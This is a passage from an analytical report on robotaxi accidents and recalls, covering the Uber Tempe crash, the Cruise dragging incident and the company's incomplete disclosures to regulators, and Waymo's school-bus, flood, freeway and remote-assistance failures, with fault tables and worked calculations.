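The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, Herzberg's crossing of the road, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

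This order makes the operator's lapse look more exceptional than it was. The NTSB itself cited decades of research supporting Arnold and Toner's point that attention fades when a system usually works. The operator had driven this loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Replacing her with a more conscientious person might have saved Herzberg, but the next operator in the same job would still have been prone to look away.

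Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors rarely checked the videos that revealed the violations. It had cameras pointing at every operator, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash.

Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Its test cars used to carry a second person, who watched the system and noted unusual events. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both people's work to one operator, which let it run more cars. It had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

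Uber was equally familiar with the pedestrian hazard. It trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from marked crossings, though its software was poorly designed to handle them. The operators reported meeting such people in Tempe, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median beside the crash site had brick paving that looked like a path, next to signs telling people not to cross.

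| Fault in Tempe | Class | Change that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS never recognised a pedestrian | Performance insufficiency | Better recognition of people pushing bicycles |
| It disregarded past positions when the label changed | Performance insufficiency | Keep the positions whatever the label |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a marked crossing | Missing or wrong rule | Add that goal |
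| The ADS delayed braking and would not brake hard to soften an impact | Missing or wrong rule | Brake fully as soon as a collision is likely |
| The factory emergency braking was off | Organisational failure | Separate the radar frequencies and keep it on |
| The operator watched her phone | Operational error | Alert her as soon as she looks away |
| Uber used one operator and rarely checked the videos | Organisational failure | Restore the second operator and review the videos |

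No broken component appears in the table because the NTSB found none.

Keeping an object's past positions is the most important change, since it required no better sensor and would have worked even if the label was wrong. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software that kept these positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber knew which crash the software had to avoid, so the simulation is weak evidence about other crashes, but it is better evidence that Uber could have fixed the problem. Within nine months the company had also solved the radar conflict and was testing with Volvo's braking switched on.

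Some of the faults look worse in hindsight than they would have beforehand. The table covers only Herzberg, whereas the ADS was tracking everything around the car, and nobody had marked her as the object that mattered. The police officer who tested visibility after the crash could see a colleague from 194 metres, but was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there.

Uber's concern about false alarms was also reasonable. Another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, so needless hard braking was dangerous. This helps explain the one-second delay, but not why the system didn't warn the operator when the delay began. A warning would not have added any risk of a rear-end crash.

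### San Francisco, October 2023

The San Francisco accident began at about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, when a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

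Exponent timed what followed against the Cruise car's own impact with her, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan's:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan, which has swerved left and then right |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The ADS starts to brake and steer, at about 19 mph |
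| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
| +5.8 | The ADS registers a fault from a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software had correctly labelled and tracked both, and their forecast paths were consistent with a collision. The planning program checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path and made no allowance for a collision between them. The Cruise car sped up after the Nissan hit her.

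Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The figures Cruise published seem to suggest a better chance of avoiding her. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped short of her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her about 2.1 seconds before that point, which is a long time for a computer. Exponent's reasoning may be in the blacked-out passages.

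Its comparison with human drivers is better supported, though the margin is thin. It allowed two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over a second to brake. Even the fastest driver would have needed about 3.1 seconds to react and brake, but had only 2.9.

On the published evidence, it is doubtful that the car's first impact with the woman was preventable misbehaviour, but the dragging is a much clearer case.

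### How the car came to move off again

When the car hit something, its collision-detection program used the object's last tracked position to estimate the point of impact. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that this program used could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the program registered a side collision, although the woman was in front of the car.

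A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the ADS instead ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop and drove on to find another.

One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The ADS detected her legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. As she resisted the car's movement, its traction control activated, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The ADS, which had never established that a person was underneath, treated the mismatch as a mechanical fault and ordered an immediate stop.

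Employees told Quinn Emanuel that Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. Its programming would have let it travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

| Fault in San Francisco | Class | Change that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS did not respond to the collision in the next lane | Missing or wrong rule | Slow down when a vehicle beside the car is about to hit someone |
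| It lost track of the woman as she fell | Performance insufficiency | Keep treating the space where she fell as occupied by a person |
| It registered a frontal impact as a side impact | Performance insufficiency | Assume the more dangerous location when the position is uncertain |
| It could move the car after a side impact with a person | Missing or wrong rule | Stay still until someone has checked around and under the car |
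| The map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly | Operational error | Correct the label |
| It did not recognise a person under the car | Performance insufficiency | Detect people there, or stop at once if a wheel slips after an impact |

As in Tempe, the investigators found no broken component. The woman's crossing and the Nissan driver's failure to brake also contributed to the accident, but Cruise could not have corrected either.

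Correcting the map would probably have kept the car still, but only because the car was already in the right lane. A rule to stay still after any contact with a person would have worked in any lane, and would not have required the car to determine which part of it had hit her. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

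Hindsight makes both detecting the woman and deciding to stay still look easier than they were. Her legs are obvious in the camera footage to anyone who already knows she is there. Staying still can be the wrong choice after other collisions, since a car that has lost a mirror on a fast road may be safer at the kerb. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", and being hit by two cars in three seconds is certainly rare. But the rule could have failed without the Nissan, because any pedestrian a car knocks down may end up beneath it, as drivers knew long before 2023.

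### What Cruise told officials

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise had video that proved the reports wrong, and its leaders focused on correcting them. At 12:16 am its communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, which they did not yet know was false.

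At 3:45 am an engineer, Matt Wood, told colleagues on the company's internal messaging system that the car had moved again after the collision. Managers discussed the dragging at a 6 am meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. But Cruise kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon.

That day Cruise briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and a group of city agencies. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions. According to notes from one discussion held to prepare for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging during that meeting. Wood's internet connection kept failing, and at least two participants remembered that he paused the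 video at the impact and never restarted it.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played the full video, and an examination of Wood's computer could not settle the matter. Only the city's transport, police and fire departments are known to have both seen the video without technical problems and discussed the dragging that day.

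It is harder to blame a bad connection for the omissions in Cruise's written reports. The Standing General Order requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report to NHTSA, filed on the afternoon of 3 October, left out the dragging. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had drafted the report, and lawyers had edited it. In its follow-up on 10 October, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. It first included the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for this and the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

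Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it did not interview the officials, and some contractors were unavailable or refused to speak to it. It also quoted a message in which an employee said a colleague had called Cruise lucky that the DMV "didn't pick up on the dragging". At least some people inside the company seem to have understood that the officials had missed something important, though the message does not prove a plan to hide it.

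The concealment, deliberate or not, was an organisational failure. It happened after the woman was injured and did not contribute to her injuries, but it delayed the people responsible for judging whether the rest of the fleet was safe. By January 2024 the chief executive had resigned, nine executives had lost their jobs and Cruise had laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

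### How far to trust the investigations

The NTSB, which was independent of Uber, examined training, staffing and management as well as software in the Tempe accident. Exponent worked for Cruise, relied on the company's data, and had no mandate to review its safety culture. Quinn Emanuel did not review Cruise's safety processes either. Neither firm looked for organisational failures, which is why the San Francisco table lists none. It is unclear from their work whether anyone at Cruise had questioned the pull-over rule before the accident.

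A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants, and its analysis as heavily redacted. That is a good reason for caution about the findings that favour Cruise, such as the doubt over whether the car could have avoided the woman. It is less reason to doubt the findings that hurt the company, since Exponent had nothing obvious to gain by reporting that a human driver would have stayed put.

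Detailed logs do not always explain a failure. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of a Tesla with only driver assistance that drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016. NTSB staff could tell from the data that the system had not detected the lorry, but not why. The Tempe investigators had a better record, which showed how the system classified Herzberg at each moment. That record explains the system's forecasts of her movement much better than it explains why a woman with a bicycle was classified as a vehicle.

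In the Florida crash, too, the findings depended heavily on what each investigator asked. The highway patrol blamed the lorry driver, and NHTSA concluded that the Tesla's driver was also at fault. The NTSB went further and examined how the car and its driver had worked together.

### Mechanism and frequency

An investigation of one accident can establish how a fault led to harm, and one case is enough to prove that harm can happen that way. It can also show that the fault extends beyond one car. The rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet, for example, was running the same system as the car that killed Herzberg.

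The San Francisco accident gives only a rough idea of how often such accidents happen. It was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. If such injuries occur independently, one in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. Even this range overstates how much we can learn from the data, because the accident itself determined when people stopped to count.

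Adding Tempe to the sample would not help. Both accidents were investigated because they were severe, and no one investigates when an ADS loses track of a pedestrian who then reaches the pavement safely. Estimating how often Uber's fault put people in danger would require searching the fleet's logs for every pedestrian whose label had changed, and working out how many the car would have hit without an operator's help. The two companies also ran different software under different supervision, so an average of their records would not accurately describe either company.

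The day after the San Francisco accident, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how its cars detected pedestrians underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall safety record. That record was relevant to how soon another person might be hurt, but not to whether the fault existed. By then, the engineers had already shown the company's leaders that the car had stopped and then driven on with a woman underneath.

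## Repeated faults in recall and defect files

After the San Francisco accident, Cruise's leaders kept their cars running with a fault that engineers had already told them about. Waymo has faced similar decisions several times since 2025. Federal files record what the company did each time and, in some cases, whether the repair worked.

A company that issues a recall must send NHTSA a report, and the cause given in it is the company's own account. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation also opens a preliminary evaluation when it suspects a defect, and a recall query when it suspects that a recall has not fixed one.

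### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an evaluation on 17 October. Its investigators noted in the opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and they thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

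Waymo explained the fault in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its ADS to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature for clearing the road was older and had not caused this behaviour before.

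As an invented example of how that can happen, suppose the planning program gives a penalty of 10 to any path past a stopped school bus. It gives a penalty of 15 to blocking a priority vehicle, multiplied by the probability that the car is blocking one. If the prediction program puts that probability at 20%, the penalty for waiting is 3 and the car waits. If a new version puts it at 80%, the penalty for waiting is 12 and the car passes the bus. The planning code is the same in both cases, so an engineer who checked only that code would find no change.

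The recall report also has a chronology:

| Date | What Waymo did or found |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Releases the new software, which is in broad use by mid-September |
| 22 September | Records the first known event, in which a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then carries on |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
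| 5 to 17 November | Installs the fix on all affected cars, in stages |
| 2 December | A safety board reviews the problem, including how often human drivers pass buses, and decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Files the recall, covering 3,067 cars |

Waymo started installing the fix 44 days after the first known event, which is quick for a car recall. But its engineers had found the cause in October and knew that the behaviour began with the August release. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses until the fix was ready. It could perhaps have gone back to the older software, though that might have restored other faults that the release had corrected. The incidents of early November therefore look more preventable than those of September.

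The fix did not end the problem in Austin. On 20 November, the school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, the car passed while a child who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that updates were in place, but they are weak evidence against the fix because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had it yet.

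The district told Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused, saying the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Cummings said a pause was "not a heavy lift", since it need only last 45 minutes at each end of the school day. The district had asked for more than eight hours a day, which would have cost Waymo a good part of its weekday business, but the company could have offered the shorter pause Cummings described.

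On 24 November Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it planned to file a recall for its fix. When Waymo filed one, every affected car had already been running the new software for three weeks, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

### The remote assistant's answer

The best-documented failure after the recall had a different cause. It happened in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped on a five-lane road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

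The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop, one of them following the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt.

The December remedy could not have prevented this, because it only stopped the ADS from prioritizing clearing the road over waiting, and here the ADS did wait. The ADS evidently could not tell from its own sensors whether the signals were active, and a human assistant then gave it the wrong answer. In the classification used for Tempe and San Francisco, the ADS's inability to tell was a performance insufficiency and the assistant's answer was an operational error. The preliminary report gives no reason for the assistant's mistake.

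The arrangement also had a design weakness, because a wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps another minute. Waymo could have required a second person to confirm any "no", or programmed the car to stay stopped until the arms folded away. A second person would help less if both people were looking at the same unclear picture. Waiting for the arms would not depend on anyone's judgment, but a car behind a broken-down bus with a jammed arm would be stranded until someone intervened.

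NHTSA had anticipated the issue in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December. The first question covered the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

### Whether the school-bus remedy worked

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the recall. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park to test two of its cars for four hours, and that two or three more violations followed. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March.

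On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

That majority shows that the remedy was incomplete, but it could still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. There were about 13 weeks of school between the August release and 17 November, and roughly 35 between that date and the opening of the query. If NHTSA's count covers the whole period and incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 73% of them would fall after the fix. Even if the weekly rate had dropped by 60%,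 slightly more than half would. NHTSA has not published the total or the dates needed to determine whether the rate fell.

Austin's figures suggest that violations declined. The district counted 19 in the first three months of the school year and about five in the next two. Waymo told reporters in November that it had received no citations since March. Schools were in session for about 20 weeks between March and November, and at the rate of those first three months, Austin alone would have had 30 violations in that time. A citation requires a camera or a witness and a police force willing to write the ticket, so some violations may have gone uncited. But unless enforcement fell sharply, the cars had probably improved a good deal by the spring, several months after Waymo first told the district that the updates were in place.

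Comparing the cars with human drivers is harder. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports a 2025 survey estimate of about 39.3 million illegal passings in the United States, and Austin's buses alone now record a little over 7,000 a year. If half of Austin's fell between August and mid-January, Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of the city's total for that period. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than that share of encounters with stopped buses. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can check Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers, which Koopman calls a sleight of hand in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

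Human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, an Austin school police official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026), but "the Waymos were not learning". Comparing one driver with a whole fleet seems fair, even though any single Waymo car may have passed only one bus, because a shared program is supposed to let the whole fleet learn from one car's mistake. In Austin, the fleet took months to do so.

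### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its automated driving system (ADS) detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, a car with the defect might slow for such water without stopping.

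This accident was very likely preventable. Two flash flood warnings were in force around the city that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, and rescuers pulled at least one person from fast-moving water. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Since Waymo could make these changes within hours of the accident, it could almost certainly have made them the day before. It called the restrictions "additional", so it seems to have had some flood limits already and to have set them too loosely.

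Teaching the car to judge water is harder. A camera records the surface of a flood but not its depth, and water can scatter or absorb lidar pulses. A car that stopped for every puddle would be a hazard on a 40 mph road. This may be why Waymo restricted where its cars went before it changed how they drove. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to file an amended report.

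That month Electrek (2026) expected service in San Antonio to resume within the week, but the suspension lasted five months, according to UA.News. Waymo apparently did not trust its new limits enough to run cars in the city where those limits were first needed.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo describes two sets of incidents in freeway construction zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

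Waymo said the ADS may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A driver who swerves out of a slow lane and through a line of cones makes the second mistake. The risk is mainly to road workers, who are on foot and expect the cones to keep traffic out.

The April measures had dealt mainly with the circumstances of the first wave. Better information about closures helps when a highway agency has announced them and the information reaches the car, but it does much less for a car that can see the cones and drives between them. Twelve of the 13 incursions happened on two days, which also fits the worry that every car shares one flaw. The roadworks may explain some of that clustering, because a confusing closure can mislead one car after another, including cars with human drivers.

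On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars. In the first version of its recall report, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised unspecified software improvements. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Remote assistants can also do more to help a car that has entered one. Slowing the car and remote help are valuable because they still work when the software fails to recognise a construction zone or rank it correctly.

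All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo had begun returning to freeways four days earlier, though the return seems to have been gradual, since Hubbard gives a figure of more than two months without freeway driving. A new incursion occurred on 5 November. One event in four months is a much lower rate than 13 in five weeks, so the remedy may well have made the fault rarer, but did not eliminate it.

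### The Santa Monica collision

A collision between a Waymo car and a child raises the question of how cautiously the car should have been driving beforehand. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car, now empty, turned left into a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran across the road in front of it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

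According to Waymo, quoted in Education Week (2026), the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, whereas in Waymo's computer model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has (6/14)² = 18% of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the difference in speed means that the modelled driver started braking about 0.3 seconds later. On this evidence the car reacted very well and probably spared the girl a worse injury.

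But the comparison appears to take the approach speed of 17 mph as given. A car braking at a constant rate loses the same amount of *v*² over the same distance, whatever its starting speed. Between starting to brake and hitting the girl, the Waymo car's *v*² fell from 17² to about 6², a loss of about 289 − 36 = 253. A car braking equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before it reached her if its starting speed had been below √253 ≈ 15.9 mph.

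The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit where it hit the girl, but it had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. If it had kept to 15 mph for about two more seconds, it would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of her. The human driver in Waymo's model reacts more slowly and would have had to approach at about 12 mph to stop in time. At 13 mph, that driver would have hit her no harder than the Waymo car did.

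The comparison depends on whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph or at 12. NHTSA opened its investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), in which it lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car showed appropriate caution. Many parents would slow to a crawl beside a queue of cars letting out children, but many others would consider 17 mph cautious enough. The calculation also depends on luck, since the girl could have run out a metre closer to the car.

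The approach speed was the easiest factor for Waymo to change. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school during drop-off time, so Waymo's system had the location and the hour. A rule to stay below 15 mph for another 100 metres would have delayed the next passenger by a few seconds. A slower approach would probably have prevented the collision, even though the car braked better than a person would have.

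### Smaller recalls

Waymo's earlier recalls followed less serious events. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software mispredicted its path both times. In May 2024 a Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley at 8 mph. The ADS had detected the pole but underestimated the damage from hitting it, and the map had no hard edge to keep the car away. In 2025 the company recalled about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains.

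In both the pole collision and the San Antonio flood, the ADS detected the obstacle but the planning program underrated it. A low-speed collision with a pole can therefore be a useful warning if engineers ask what else the program might be underrating.

Zoox had a case closer to the Cruise accident. In May 2025 an electric-scooter rider ran into an empty Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it, and the car then moved off to complete its turn. It did not touch the rider again. Zoox recalled 270 cars and changed the software to keep a car still when a person might be very close to it. The accident happened 19 months after the Cruise accident in the same city, so Zoox should already have known about the danger. In December 2025 Zoox issued a recall of 332 cars because they sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions.

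### Why known rules lost and fixes failed

These developers had all considered the need to stop for school buses and stay out of floods. The Atlanta car stopped for the bus at first, and the San Antonio car slowed for the water. In the bus and flood recalls, and at least partly in the freeway recall, the ADS had the relevant information, but another consideration outweighed it.

A planning program that weighs every factor against the others is flexible, but any of its rules can be outweighed. The alternative is to make a few rules absolute, so that the program never considers a path past a school bus's extended stop arm. A car with that rule would stay stopped even if a police officer waved traffic past a disabled bus. For school buses this drawback seems acceptable, because such exceptions are rare and a remote assistant has time to deal with them.

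Cummings suspects a broader cause, that Waymo has been moving from modular software towards end-to-end learning. She told The Verge that the incidents had "all the hallmarks" of a change in architecture. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two. Its recall report partly supports her, because a change to one component set off the failure. But the report also describes separate steps of predicting, judging and yielding, which sounds more like a modular system than a single network. Other experts pointed to Waymo's stated wish for its cars to drive more assertively. A feature that moves a car along so that it doesn't hold up others would fit that explanation, although it was in the software before August 2025.

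The remedies failed partly because a recall report describes a particular mechanism, while police and parents count every illegal pass of a school bus, whatever the cause. A car can pass a bus because its software sets the wrong priorities, because it does not recognise the lights, or because a person in Michigan misreads a picture. The November fix dealt with the first of these. Evidence at the time suggested that this would not be enough. Waymo linked 12 citations to the mechanism in its recall report, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Some of the difference may be violations that nobody ticketed. In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that the company was collecting data on the buses' lighting patterns, which suggests that recognition was also a problem.

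A company can find out sooner that a fix has failed if the fault is common. Austin's cameras were catching 1.5 violations a week. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of two weeks of term without a violation would have been e⁻³, or 5%, so two such weeks would have been fair evidence that it had helped. Waymo could tell by early December that the fix was incomplete, because violations were still coming in. The freeway fault was much harder to check because its incursions came in clusters. Four weeks passed without any between the second and third dates, and a month without incursions after a repair would have looked the same.

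Repairs fail in ordinary cars as well. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on a Ford software update that was supposed to stop rear-view cameras from freezing, after five owners complained that theirs still froze. In these cars, though, a driver can turn round and look when the camera freezes.

### Which faults reach the files

Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, which is probably one reason it has so many of the known violations, as The Verge points out. Cars may have passed buses in other cities without being recorded.

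Company size and candour also distort the record. Waymo drives far more than its American rivals, so it would have more recalls even if its cars were safer. A company that reports its faults promptly also has more faults on file than one that disputes them. Throughout 2025 Tesla had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports as confidential, so outsiders have little basis for comparing its driverless service with Waymo's. Waymo also withholds information, and the public copy of its reply to NHTSA about Santa Monica shows all the agency's questions with the answers left blank.

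The number of cars in a recall does not show how often a fault occurs. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a defect that it linked to only 12 citations. An investigation does not establish a fault either. Until NHTSA reports a finding, its inquiry into Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer, shows only that the agency suspects a fault.

The same bias affects any estimate of how often software fixes work. NHTSA opens a recall query when it doubts a remedy, so the files leave out repairs that worked without raising doubts. The files do show that a fix can reach every car in a fleet within two weeks without stopping the dangerous behaviour. To find out how often that happens, NHTSA would need companies to report each fault's rate per encounter, before and after the repair.

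## Stoppages of whole fleets and the limits of remote support

Most of the incidents behind Waymo's recalls involved cars that kept moving when they should have stopped, but stopping has risks too. Traffic can usually get round one robotaxi that stops at a junction, but several can block every lane, trap the buses behind them and delay the tow trucks sent for them.

The risk to emergency vehicles grows quickly as stalled cars block more junctions. Suppose an ambulance must cross 12 junctions, and stalled cars block junctions independently of one another. If they block one junction in 100, the ambulance has an 11% chance of meeting a blockage. If they block one in five, the chance is 93%, and any detour will probably have blockages too.

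### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then cross in turn. But sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days on the road, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The check made sense because a car that mistook a red light for a dead one could drive into cross traffic.

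According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at around noon, and for about five hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

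Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both wrongly give 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. The average was about two stops per car, and some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

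More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, a spokesperson told KQED, and first responders moved two. Waymo also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Neither the 96% nor the 7,000 takes into account how long the cars waited, so a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then drove on would apparently count as a success in both.

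### How a queue of requests grows

Waymo has not published how many requests its assistants received or how quickly they answered them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day they receive 12 a minute, and cars hardly wait. During a power cut, 600 cars each send a request after every 20 minutes of driving, which comes to 30 a minute.

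If λ requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer μ a minute, the backlog after t minutes is (λ − μ)t, and a new request waits (λ − μ)t/μ minutes. With λ = 30 and μ = 20, the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the growth slows as more of the fleet stops. With that correction, the backlog is 200(1 − e^(−t/20)).

| Minutes into the power cut | Backlog at a constant 30 requests a minute | Wait for a new request | Backlog if waiting cars send no requests | Wait for a new request |
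|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 cars | 5 minutes | 79 cars | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 300 cars | 15 minutes | 155 cars | 8 minutes |
| 60 | 600 cars | 30 minutes | 190 cars | 10 minutes |

The corrected queue levels off at 200 cars, each waiting ten minutes, but only because a third of the fleet is standing still. When the power returns and requests fall to 12 a minute, the assistants need another 25 minutes to clear the backlog.

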